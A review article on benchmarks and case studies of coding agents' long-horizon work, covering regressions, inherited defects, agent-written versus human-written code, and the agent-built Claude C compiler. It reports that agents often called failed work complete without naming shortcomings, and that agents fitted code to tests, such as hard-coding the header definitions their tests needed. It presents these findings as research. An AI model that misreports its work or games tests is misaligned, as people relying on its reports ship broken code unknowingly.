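In an invented example, one wrong date format produces a chain of five events. An agent changes the format at milestone 4 and breaks a test of the export function (root cause). The test still fails at milestones 5 and 6 (inherited both times). At milestone 7, the test can't run because its file no longer compiles (missing). At milestone 8, the agent fixes both problems (healed).

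In the real runs, inherited failures and missing tests made up a growing share of events as the series went on. Agents repaired some of their earlier mistakes, but according to Deng and Chen, regressions accumulated faster than repairs.

Deng and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the agent's changes with the original solution, the specification and the test results, and assign each chain a cause. The options were a logic error (the right target but faulty code), an omission, or an unnecessary change that broke something. Logic errors accounted for about 57% of all events. Because this figure counts events rather than mistakes, a fault that lasts for 10 milestones counts far more than one the agent fixes straight away. Sonnet 4.6 was also judging work by another model from the same family, and the two may miss some of the same errors.

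A milestone in Dubbo shows how small the initial mistake can be. Dubbo passes each parameter of an incoming request through a series of components until one accepts it. The task was to stop the last component from converting data streams. In the original solution, that component still accepts a stream but leaves it unconverted. The agent made it reject streams, so no component accepted the parameter and three old tests failed.

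Other defects leave no chain because no test fails. In Nushell, the agent had to make the compiler report an error when a `break` or `continue` command appears outside a loop. The original solution adds a check and makes an exception for one known false alarm. The agent instead deleted the function the compiler uses to check whether it is inside a loop, and suppressed the error in every block of code. The tests still passed because another part of the compiler happened to catch the misplaced commands. A later feature that needs the deleted function would have to restore it first.

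### How the agents explored and tested

Agents that read and searched the code more tended to score higher than others in the same harness. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each ran more than 7,000 read and search commands, partly by using subagents to study different areas of the code. Agents that ran more tests did not always score higher. GPT-5.2 Codex rarely ran any, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran a great many, and neither did well. Scores were highest with a moderate amount of testing and lowest when agents repeatedly edited the same files without running tests.

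These are correlations across a small number of models. A stronger model may read more code and also write better code, without one causing the other. The cause could also run the other way, since an agent whose project is already broken has more reason to keep editing the same files. Every agent was instructed to run existing tests or write new ones to check for regressions, so the runs do show that the instruction alone wasn't enough to prevent them.

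### SWE-CI and SWE-STEPS

Other benchmarks also carry agents' code forward in real projects. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, built 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project, and the goal is to pass the tests of a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits further on. An "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them, and the system runs the tests again, for up to 20 rounds. (The published release has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).)

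The main measure is how much of the gap between the two versions the agents have closed. If the old version passes 100 tests, the later one passes 150 and the agents' code passes 130, the result for that round is 0.6. The benchmark's EvoScore averages the results from all rounds and can weight later rounds more heavily, which favours code that stays easy to change.

Most of the 20 models avoided breaking previously passing tests in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. Because the projects and procedure differ from those in SWE-Milestone, the result strengthens the case that regressions are common in long series of changes. However, the programmer agent was not allowed to run tests, and agents in normal use would catch some of these regressions before finishing.

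Chen and colleagues also report that regressions became more frequent in later rounds for most models (12 of 20). That is hardly more than chance would produce, and the requirements left for the later rounds are probably harder. As in SWE-Milestone, the rate of new damage may be rising, but this is unproven.

SWE-CI's comparison with human code is more informative because, unlike SlopCodeBench, it has human solutions to the same problems. On tasks that the agents solved, all 20 models scored worse than the human developers on a maintainability index that accounts for cyclomatic complexity, even though the agents had changed fewer lines. The comparison is still not quite even, because the people were developing their project as a whole and the agents were working towards a fixed set of tests.

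*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) introduced SWE-STEPS, which is built from chains of dependent pull requests. Agents get these either as successive requests in a conversation or all at once in a requirements document, so two common ways of delegating a project can be compared. *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, too, concluded that scores on isolated tasks are inflated and miss the long-term effects on code quality.

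### Newer models

The SWE-Milestone paper covers models from late 2025 and early 2026. Newer models almost reach the maximum score on some benchmarks of isolated tasks. Claude Opus 5 solves 97% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to Vals AI, which runs benchmarks independently of the model makers.

Long series are still much harder. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine recent models on 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each. Each step is a substantial request, such as upgrading a Lua interpreter to the next version of the language, with a time limit of two to four hours. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but completed a whole task without failing a step in only 18.5% of its runs. If its failures had been independent and evenly spread, it would have completed an eight-step task about 1% of the time, so many of the failures must fall in the same runs.

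Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Code left over from the failed step could explain some of that difference. But most steps repeat the tests of earlier behaviour, so an unrepaired fault can make an agent fail the next step even if its new work is good. The difference could also arise because hard tasks tend to be hard at every step and weak models fail more often on all tasks. Zeng and colleagues plan to add runs that start from clean code, which would help separate these explanations.

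Only 12% of the failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit, so lack of time was rarely the problem. In 52% of a sample of final reports from failed steps, the agent described the work as complete and mentioned no shortcoming. Many of the agents had checked their work only against the public tests or tests they had written themselves. A person who relied on those reports would have given the next instruction without knowing that anything was wrong.

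Results on simpler web applications are more encouraging. In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), nine models built 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests on Replit, a software-building platform that uses the benchmark to choose its models. A browser agent then checked the finished products against 544 test plans. The three best models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds passed every plan. With an average of 32 plans per product, a 2% failure rate would leave nearly half the products with at least one failed plan if failures were independent.

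Over three releases of one model family, the share of flawless builds on the publicly released products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. Agents can evidently get much better at this work in a few model generations. Catasta tested the products only once they were finished, so regressions that an agent later repaired do not count against it, whereas they would in SWE-Milestone.

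## SWE-Maintain and CodeThread: whether agent-written code hinders the next agent

In 2026, two research groups ran paired tests in which an agent attempted the same later task twice, once on code written by human developers and once on code written by an agent. The model, instruction and hidden tests also stayed the same, so the difference in success rates over many tasks measures the effect of inheriting agent-written rather than human-written code.

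Suppose an agent solves 55 of 100 tasks on human code and 49 of the same tasks on agent code, a drop of 6 percentage points. It might have solved 39 tasks on both, 16 only on human code and 10 only on agent code. Some of those 26 split results are due to chance, since agents don't always get the same result twice even on identical code. Chance should produce about as many splits in each direction, so the evidence that agent code is harder to work on is the difference between 16 and 10. With only 26 splits, that difference could easily be chance too, so these experiments need hundreds of tasks attempted on both kinds of code.

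SWE-Maintain and CodeThread both found that agent-written code lowered the next agent's score by about 5 points on average, but they disagree about why. SWE-Maintain attributes the drop to earlier tests that the inherited code already fails. CodeThread used only agent code that passed the existing tests and still found a drop.

### Three tasks on one project

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a set of 100 episodes built from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each episode consists of three changes in the order the project's developers made them. The researchers replayed the developers' changes and kept an episode only if the tests for each earlier change still passed after every later one, apart from a few tests that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test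 fails during an agent's run, the cause is the agent's code, not a conflict between the required changes.

An agent does the first task on the developers' code. It then does the second task twice, in a fresh session each time, once on the developers' version of the first change and once on its own version. The third task works the same way, with two earlier changes instead of one. Pan and colleagues ran five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That gave 1,996 pairs of second and third tasks.

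The main measure counts a task as resolved only if its own tests and those of all earlier tasks pass. The last column of the table is based only on the task's own tests.

| Later tasks | Pairs | Resolved on developers' code | Resolved on agent's own code | Difference (points) | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Own code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
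| Own code passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Own code passes, and the next task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code (95% confidence interval −7.2 to −4.1), and they did worse on it in all ten combinations of system and model. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was +1.8 points, so the later losses are unlikely to be due to chance. The average gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. No combination resolved all three tasks in more than 24% of its episodes.

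Agents failed more of the later tasks when they built on their own code, but they did little extra work when they succeeded. On the 325 later tasks that agents resolved from both starting points, they typically used about 3% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) when starting from their own code.

In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own code already failed tests from earlier tasks when the new task began. Agents ended with every test passing in 1.9% of those pairs. When the agent's own code passed the earlier tests and didn't already solve the next task, agents did at least as well on it as on the developers' code, with a difference of +2.7 points (interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave for later agents lies mainly in failing tests, not in code that is harder to maintain.

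*SWE-Residual* (2026), another benchmark, also points to a large effect of inherited work. It reports that three agents failed 62% to 81% of the time on tasks they had completed from a clean start when they instead started from earlier work. Including only tasks an agent had already completed exaggerates the drop, because the agent would also have failed some of them on a second clean attempt.

### How an agent copies its own fault

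One of the projects in SWE-Maintain, python_unidiff, reads diffs, which list the lines changed between two versions of a file. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first had to add a function that reads a diff from a string. The developers had solved this by wrapping the string so the program could read it like an open file. The agent instead split the string into lines with a command that also strips the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The agent couldn't see those tests, so it had no sign that anything was wrong.

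The next task was to let the program's main class accept a string directly. The agent passed when working from the developers' code, where it wrapped the string as they had, but failed when working from its own code, where it reused the line-splitting command. The same fault was now in two places, so correcting one in a later session would leave the other. This kind of fault spreads partly because following the conventions of existing code is normally good practice.

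The second example, parse_crontab, reads schedules for recurring jobs. The same agent had to make it work under Python 3, which no longer has `xrange`, a Python 2 function for counting loops. The developers defined `xrange` once for the whole file, as another name for its Python 3 equivalent. The agent replaced it only in the function the task required. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. Later code from the project's history used `xrange` elsewhere in the file. When the agent did the third task on its own version, 8 of 10 tests failed because code unrelated to the task used the undefined name.

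This case counts against the main finding, because the agent's code had passed every earlier test and still caused a failure. But the code that exposed the problem was written by developers who relied on their own definition of `xrange`. Anyone adding the same lines to the agent's version would have got an error the first time they ran them. The example is weak evidence that agents can't build on a narrow fix, and better evidence that that fix can conflict with other people's later work.

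### What the agents could not see

The 1.9% figure is not a fair estimate of how often agents would repair inherited failures in normal use, because the agents couldn't run the failing tests, nobody had told them that anything was broken, and their instructions covered only the new task. In most real projects, the tests for a finished feature stay in the code, and continuous integration reports when one fails. Pan and colleagues sensibly recommend running the tests of all earlier tasks after every change, but they did not measure how much this would help.

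Many of the inherited failures are also not regressions. Across the ten combinations, agents passed the first task's tests in about 43% of their runs, so about 57% of second tasks began with a failing test because the first attempt had failed. In 28% of the failing starting points, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. The comparison is then partly between a project that has the earlier feature and one that doesn't, which matters because 145 of the 200 later tasks extend, modify or depend on earlier behaviour. Neither model was among the strongest available, and a stronger one would complete more of the first tasks.

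A further 26% of the failing starting points had missing names or mismatched function signatures. Some of these agents may have written working code under a name the tests didn't expect, especially as the median instruction was only 24 words long. But mismatched names can't explain the whole loss, because when the only inherited failures were wrong results from code that ran, agents still solved the new task 4.4 percentage points less often than on the developers' code.

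The finding of no disadvantage depends on the measure. When agents must pass the earlier tests as well as complete the new task, the interval excludes a loss of more than half a point. When only the new task counts, the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6, so it doesn't rule out a loss of nearly 4 points. The tasks in this group were also easier. On the developers' code, agents resolved 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% of the others.

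Structural defects had little room to build up. The median project has 1,744 lines of code, and the developers' solution to a task typically changes 17 lines in one file, far less than a milestone in SWE-Milestone. Two small edits to a small program can't create the duplication and tangled logic that make the 40th change difficult.

Pan and colleagues also looked for properties of the agents' earlier changes that predicted later failures, such as their size and their cognitive complexity, a measure that penalises nested logic. They found none, but the analysis included only 36 cases in which an agent succeeded on the developers' code and failed on its own code, so the estimates are very imprecise. For the number of other parts of the program that depend on the changed code, the results are consistent with anything from a third lower odds of failure to more than five times higher. The clearest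 pattern was that later tasks went better when the agent's earlier change had already touched the functions that the next task needed.

### CodeThread: replacing human functions with agent functions

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeThread, a method that turns a single benchmark task, such as fixing a reported bug, into two steps. In the first step, CodeThread deletes the bodies of certain functions in the project but keeps their names and inputs, and an agent writes the missing code from a detailed description. In the second step, the agent does the original task twice, once with its own version of the functions and once with the human version.

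The agent's functions must pass all the tests that the human-written ones passed and still fail the tests for the second step. The first condition excludes the broken starting points that dominate SWE-Maintain, and the second ensures that the agent still has work to do.

Patel and colleagues took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages. They tested four models in the same harness, with one run per starting point. The tasks that passed the filter differed by model, so the main comparison uses the 406 that passed for all four. The table shows how many percentage points each model's success rate changed when it worked on agent code instead of human code.

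| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Models did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Many of the differences amount to very few tasks. Claude's gain of 6.2 points on FeatBench, a set of feature requests, is one task out of 16, and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points there is two tasks. Each difference on SWE-bench Multilingual is also a single task. The 13.1-point drop for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro is much more reliable, because it is a net loss of 34 tasks out of 259.

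The results are steadier when they include the tasks that not all the models shared. On average, GPT-5 lost about 1 point, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 about 5, and GLM 4.7 about 9. Patel and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's gains on two benchmarks may reflect its lower success rate on human code. That seems a weak explanation for SWE-bench Pro, where GPT-5 solved 39% of the tasks on human code, so its score had plenty of room to fall. GPT-5 may instead have written code that was easier to build on, or handled the existing code better.

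Of the 454 pairs with split outcomes, 292 (64.3%) favoured human code and 162 favoured agent code. An imbalance this large would be extremely unlikely if authorship made no difference. The pairs aren't fully independent, since one task can appear once for each model, but the overall effect is still unlikely to be due to chance. The effect was larger for refactoring tasks (8.2 points on average) and new features (6.3) than for bug fixes (4.1).

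The filter may make agent code look worse because it discards cases in which the agent's version was better than the human one. If the second step is to fix a bug, the human functions contain that bug by design. An agent that writes them correctly the first time has already solved the second step, so the filter removes the pair. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could introduce selection bias, but say that it keeps a large majority of tasks. For GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, however, the final results cover only 704 and 754 of the 1,377 tasks. Some of the missing tasks were presumably dropped because the agent's code failed the existing tests, and the published totals don't separate these from the tasks the filter removed.

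### Changes in how code handles bad input

To find out why human code won more often, Patel and colleagues compared the agent's functions with the human ones in each split pair. They calculated four standard code metrics, including cyclomatic complexity and length. They also had a language model look for differences in behaviour, particularly in how the functions check their input and handle errors.

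In one C program, the human version of a function returns zero when an operation fails, which tells the calling code to stop. The agent's version searches the error message for certain words, and if it finds one, it prints the message and continues. In a TypeScript application, the agent added a property that the human version doesn't have, which disables a menu option under some conditions. In the second step, the agent applied the same property to a new option. Clicking the new option didn't open a dialog box, and all nine tests of the new feature failed. In both cases, the agent's functions had passed every existing test.

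Among the split pairs, the odds that human code won were 1.83 times as high when the agent had changed input checks or error handling in this way (interval 1.15 to 2.92). None of the complexity measures predicted the winner. Human code also won more often on easier tasks, and when the agent wrote more code in the second step on its own version than on the human one. The extra code could be a symptom of trouble in that step rather than its cause.

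A language model assigned the label for changed error handling, but the label seems reliable. A human check confirmed it in 48 of 50 cases, and a second model's labels gave a similar result. The larger weakness is that the predictors together explain little of the variation. Patel and colleagues also had a model trace 262 failures in which human code had done better and the agent's functions behaved differently from the human ones. The difference was fully present in the final program in 86% of them, but the model linked it to the failing test in only 54 (21%). Most of the failures had another, unidentified cause.

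### Broken behaviour or messy code?

The findings of SWE-Maintain and CodeThread are closer than their conclusions suggest. Neither study found that complex or bloated code predicts the next agent's failures. The best-supported mechanism in CodeThread is also faulty behaviour, such as a program failing to report an error. The studies differ on whether agent-written code that passes the earlier tests still hinders the next agent. CodeThread's full results put the loss at about 5 points, while SWE-Maintain's interval for the new task in its passing group has an upper limit of 3.8. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but several differences in the studies' designs might.

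SWE-Maintain may have tested the earlier code more strictly than CodeThread did. Its hidden tests check the behaviour the agent was just asked to add, so a wrong default or a missing error puts the pair in the failing group. CodeThread uses tests that existed before the agent rewrote the functions, and these may barely cover the cases where the agent's version behaves differently from the original. The same fault could then count as an inherited failure in one study and as passing code in the other. If this is the main reason the results differ, the studies are compatible, and how much passing code hinders the next agent depends on how much its tests cover.

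In CodeThread, the second task is also more likely to involve agent-written code, because the agent has just rewritten functions connected with it. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks have no functional link to the earlier ones, and 78 don't change any file that the developers' earlier solutions changed. A small harmful effect would therefore be harder to detect in SWE-Maintain. CodeThread found its largest reliable drop on SWE-bench Pro, where the tasks are also bigger, with original solutions that change five files on average.

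Some of the drop in CodeThread may come from conditions that favour human code rather than from faults in the agents' work. The project's developers wrote the later tests for a program that handles errors their way, so agent code that handles them differently but reasonably can fail. The models may also have seen the human version and its fix in training. Memorisation is probably not the main cause, though, because the drops were smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which is older and better known than SWE-bench Pro. SWE-Maintain shares both problems to some degree, but its passing group excludes most of the clashes over names and interfaces.

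Additional tests could settle much of this. Researchers could write thorough tests of error handling for the functions in CodeThread and remove the agent versions that fail them. The remaining gap would show how much the agent-written code still hinders the next agent when its behaviour really matches.

### Agents on messy code that works

A more direct way to study messy code is to change a program's structure without changing its behaviour. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made six pairs of Java and Python projects this way. Agents either cleaned up a messy project or degraded a clean one by merging functions, duplicating logic and adding dead code. The tests had to keep passing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did each of 33 tasks ten times on the clean version and ten times on the messy one, for 660 runs.

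The agents passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner versions and 92.1% on the messier ones, so structure made no detectable difference to success. On cleaner code, they used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned about a third less often to files they had already edited. But leaving aside six control tasks, cleaner code took fewer input tokens in only 16 tasks and more in 11. Tasks that spanned several parts of a program benefited most from cleaner code. When the clean-up had split one huge function into many small ones, agents often had more places to read and edit, which fits the doubts about using SlopCodeBench's erosion score as a target.

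This supports the view that messy code increases agents' effort more than it reduces their success, at least over a single task. It isn't strong evidence that structure never causes failures, because pass rates above 90% leave little room for improvement, and Trivedi and Schmitt didn't check whether the agents had broken other existing tests. Both work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to define cleanliness. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 pull requests by agents, also links code quality to the number of tokens agents use to review and fix the changes.

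Poor-quality code seems to hinder weaker models more. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) had models refactor 5,000 short Python programs from programming contests. They rated each program with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that drops for problems such as deep nesting and overly complex functions. Five medium-sized models broke low-scoring programs more often than high-scoring ones, by 8.6 to 15.1 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refactored 1,000 of the programs, the difference was 2.7 percentage points and not statistically significant. In Claude Code, the same model broke only about 5% of the programs in either group.

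A smaller effect on Claude could have gone undetected, since Claude's sample was a fifth of the size. The programs were only 60 to 120 lines long, so the agents never had to navigate a large project. Still, the pattern suggests that a stronger agent can handle worse code before it starts to break things. Two of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth.

### When people take over AI-assisted code

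Patel and colleagues did not test how people build on agents' code, because that would take many developers. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier, similar experiment, run in late 2024 with AI assistants instead of autonomous agents. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 participants submitted solutions that added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, about half of them using an assistant. In the second, the other 75 each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI help.

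| Second phase | AI-assisted starting code | Starting code without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 35 |
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth of the result | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The apparently large time difference has a confidence interval running from 90 minutes faster on AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, so a slowdown of about a fifth remains possible. The second phase had 75 participants instead of the planned minimum of 128, which gave it only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Nearly half of all participants worked with interruptions, so Borg and colleagues had to use many people's own estimates of how long they had taken. The experiment makes a very large penalty for AI-assisted code unlikely but does not rule out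 a moderate one.

The code quality results were mixed. People who extended AI-assisted solutions more often made an already complex function worse (55% against 31%), usually by adding another branch to the recipe search. They also more often created long compound conditions (18% against 3%). People who extended the other solutions more often passed long lists of simple values (26% against 8%), which CodeHealth also counts as a problem. A single further change is not enough to tell whether any of these problems would slow down the fifth or tenth developer.

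Borg and colleagues gave the new developers only solutions that had passed the acceptance tests. Like the agents in SWE-Maintain's passing group, these developers never had to build on a failed attempt, so the study couldn't measure how much failed code hinders the next developer, which was the largest effect Pan and colleagues found. People were also more involved when working with the assistants of 2024 than they are with today's agents. No participant handed the whole task to an autonomous agent, and even those who let an assistant write most of the code steered it and approved its changes before submitting. Taking over a program that nobody has read could be considerably harder.

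## The Claude C compiler and Cursor's browser: large programs built with little supervision

In early 2026, two companies had teams of agents build very large programs almost from scratch and then published the code. Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler, and those of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, wrote a web browser. Neither project had a control group, so unlike SWE-Maintain and CodeThread, they can't measure how much inherited defects hinder the next session. But the agents wrote far more code than those in the two experiments, and anyone could search it for faults that the agents' own tests had missed.

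### Sixteen agents in a loop

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents had to write it in the language Rust, had no internet access, and could use no outside code except Rust's standard library. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that they produced about 100,000 lines in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, for just under $20,000.

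The harness was a short script that ran each agent in an endless loop. Every pass started a new session in a fresh container, an isolated environment that held a copy of the shared code but nothing else from earlier sessions. The prompt contained instructions to split the problem into small pieces, track them, decide what to do next and continue until the program was perfect.

An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with a name such as `parse_if_statement.txt` to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git rejected the second claim, and that agent had to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own copy, uploaded the result and removed the task's text file. No agent was in charge, and most took the next obvious problem.

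Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and how they reported results. The tests printed only a few lines, to save space in the context window, and had a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the cases. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could recognise a regression, but different agents got different samples. Carlini also watched for typical mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Nobody directed the agents while they worked, but Carlini still decided, through the tests, which faults the agents were likely to notice.

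### GCC as a reference

At first, each agent could work on a different failing test from existing compiler test suites. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source project. This division of labour stopped working with the Linux kernel, because compiling it is in effect one enormous test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

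Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established and reliable C compiler, as a reference implementation. A C program can combine files compiled by different compilers, so the test harness compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the harness could switch some of the selected files to GCC and try again.

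Suppose a program has 1,000 files and Claude's compiler translates two of them wrongly. An agent compiles 100 random files with Claude's compiler and the other 900 with GCC, and the program crashes. The agent then switches half of the 100 files to GCC. If the program still crashes, there is a faulty file among the 50 still compiled with Claude's compiler. If not, the fault is among the 50 just switched. After about seven rounds of halving, the agent has found a single faulty file. Another agent with a different random selection may find the other one, so the two agents can work at the same time. This method works only when a file fails on its own, so Carlini also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

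With a reference implementation, people don't have to write the right answer for every test. Agents can generate any number of inputs and compare the two programs' results, but this checks only those inputs and only behaviour that both programs are meant to share.

### More regressions near the end

The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processors. It also compiled large programs such as the databases PostgreSQL and SQLite and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. An earlier compiler written by Claude Opus 4.5 also passed large test suites but couldn't build any large project.

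Near the end, agents began frequently breaking existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with continuous integration and stricter rules to stop new commits from breaking working code. Automatic checks can block a faulty change, but the agent still has to find a correct one. Attempts to remove the compiler's remaining limitations were still only partly successful, and Carlini reports that new features and fixes often broke existing behaviour.

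Carlini gives no count of regressions over time. Regressions may have become more frequent because the code had become harder to change, but the compiler also had more features to break by then, and the last tasks were probably the hardest. Carlini's account fits the results of SWE-Milestone, where regressions accumulated faster than repairs, but it doesn't show which of these causes mattered most.

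One remaining task was to produce the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. That code has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's version took up more than 60, so the compiler calls GCC for this step. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were also still faulty, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.

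Some agents had the job of limiting structural defects. One merged duplicated code, because models often write a function that already exists elsewhere. Another criticised the design as a Rust developer would and restructured the code, and a third maintained the documentation. Carlini judged the result reasonable but far below the work of an expert. There was no second run without these agents, so we can't tell how much they helped.

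### Testing with random programs

A miscompilation occurs when a compiler accepts a valid program but, without warning, produces a version that behaves wrongly. The programmer may then look for the fault in source code that is correct. A defective compiler can therefore put hidden defects into any program it compiles.

John Regehr's research group develops Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs to find miscompilations (Regehr 2026). YARPGen also calculates what each program should print. Csmith's users instead compile each program with two compilers and look for differences, which is again a test against a reference. In an early trial on GitHub, Claude's compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen.

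These failure rates are compatible with the 99% pass rate on the test suites. A test written by a person often checks one feature in a typical situation, whereas a random program can combine dozens of operations in ways nobody would think of. Regehr also expected failures because, as far as the published account shows, Carlini's agents had never had to pass tests generated by these tools.

One of the miscompiled programs does little more than divide 3,357,492,005 by 3 and print the result, which should be 1,119,164,001, ignoring the remainder. The first number fits into 32 bits only as an unsigned integer, which can't be negative. If a compiler treats the same bits as a signed integer, they represent −937,475,291, and the division gives −312,491,763. Regehr found a fault of this kind in the compiler's method for speeding up division, which treated many unsigned 32-bit numbers as if they would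 also fit into the signed type. Numbers above about 2.1 billion do not fit.

Regehr ran YARPGen until it found a program that was miscompiled, then used another tool to shrink that program to a few lines. He gave the result to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.3 Codex, which had to repair the compiler and add a regression test. Its only guidance was GCC and another established compiler, which it could use as references. After 11 repairs, YARPGen ran overnight and found no miscompilation in about 200,000 programs. Csmith then found none in about 200,000 more.

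If each test program had a chance p of exposing a fault, the chance of 200,000 passes in a row would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 5% for any p above roughly 1 in 67,000. The failure rate on programs of this kind has therefore very probably fallen from about 1 in 20 to less than 1 in 67,000. However, the two tools generate only a subset of C, and Regehr has no doubt that the compiler contains more faults outside that subset. Regehr doesn't report building Linux again with the repaired compiler, and didn't examine whether the repairs were well designed. In one further case, Codex went badly wrong because the shortened program was itself invalid, and Regehr discarded the change.

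According to Codex's summaries, 10 of the 11 faults concerned the size or sign of integers. Four were in code that replaces 64-bit operations with shorter ones. In two others, the compiler used the same helper function to look up a value's type, and the function returned the type used for storage instead of the one that C prescribes. The agents seem to have repeated the same few misunderstandings in several parts of the program. Regehr considers most of the faults basic, the kind a programmer who hasn't read the C standard closely would make, and can't recall finding one like them in GCC.

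But an agent could repair them one by one. Regehr had not assumed this would be possible, because the compiler might have been so specialised for its original tests that no series of small changes could make it handle other programs. Carlini's experience probably differed because his agents were trying to add whole new capabilities, while each of Regehr's repairs started from a few lines of code that failed in a known way.

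### What reviewers saw in the design

In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler components, reviewed the compiler's design and history. The first major commit already contained the basic structure, divided into the usual stages, and the agents had written good design documents for the main parts. Lattner calls the result "a competent textbook implementation" and compares it with the early work of a strong team of undergraduates. It closely follows LLVM and GCC, which the model had almost certainly seen in training. A program with a less familiar design might have been less coherent.

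Lattner thought several weaknesses in the design suggested that the agents had aimed to pass tests rather than find a general solution. Compilers normally improve a program while it is in an internal form that is easy to analyse. Part of this one instead writes out the final instructions as text, then reads that text back in to improve it. The compiler also doesn't seem to process the system's header files, which describe the functions the operating system provides. The agents had built in the definitions their tests needed.

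Lattner considers the second shortcut the most serious, because a program that needs other definitions may fail. Lattner therefore concluded that the compiler wouldn't generalise well beyond its tests. Regehr's experiment, published two weeks later, qualifies that conclusion. After 11 repairs, the compiler could translate ordinary calculations correctly in hundreds of thousands of previously unseen programs. The repairs didn't address the header files, so the objection to that part of the design still stands.

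Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a review by an experienced compiler writer, found the source code surprisingly well organised, but also found two faults that ordinary tests would miss. The first is in a standard optimisation. If a program calculates the same product twice, a compiler can keep the first result and skip the second calculation. The agents had written code for this, but the compiler didn't apply it in the few programs the reviewer tried. The programs still gave the right results, so a test that checks only their output would pass.

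The second fault is that the compiler accepts many programs that C forbids. For example, it reports no error when a program does arithmetic on a structure, a record made up of several values. Shape of Code suggests that the model probably learned mainly from code that compiles and so rarely saw such errors. The project's goal of compiling Linux and Doom may be enough to explain the fault, because both are valid programs and a compiler can handle them without ever rejecting anything. A programmer who relied on this compiler would lose a check that normally catches mistakes at once.

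The compiled programs were also inefficient. According to Carlini, they ran less efficiently than GCC's even with all of the new compiler's optimisations switched on and all of GCC's switched off, although one agent's job was to improve their efficiency. In *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC*, shbhmrzd compared the two compilers on a series of small programs and got the same results from both in most cases. But for a function that adds two numbers, Claude's compiler copied both numbers from the processor into memory and then loaded them back.

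### Cursor's browser

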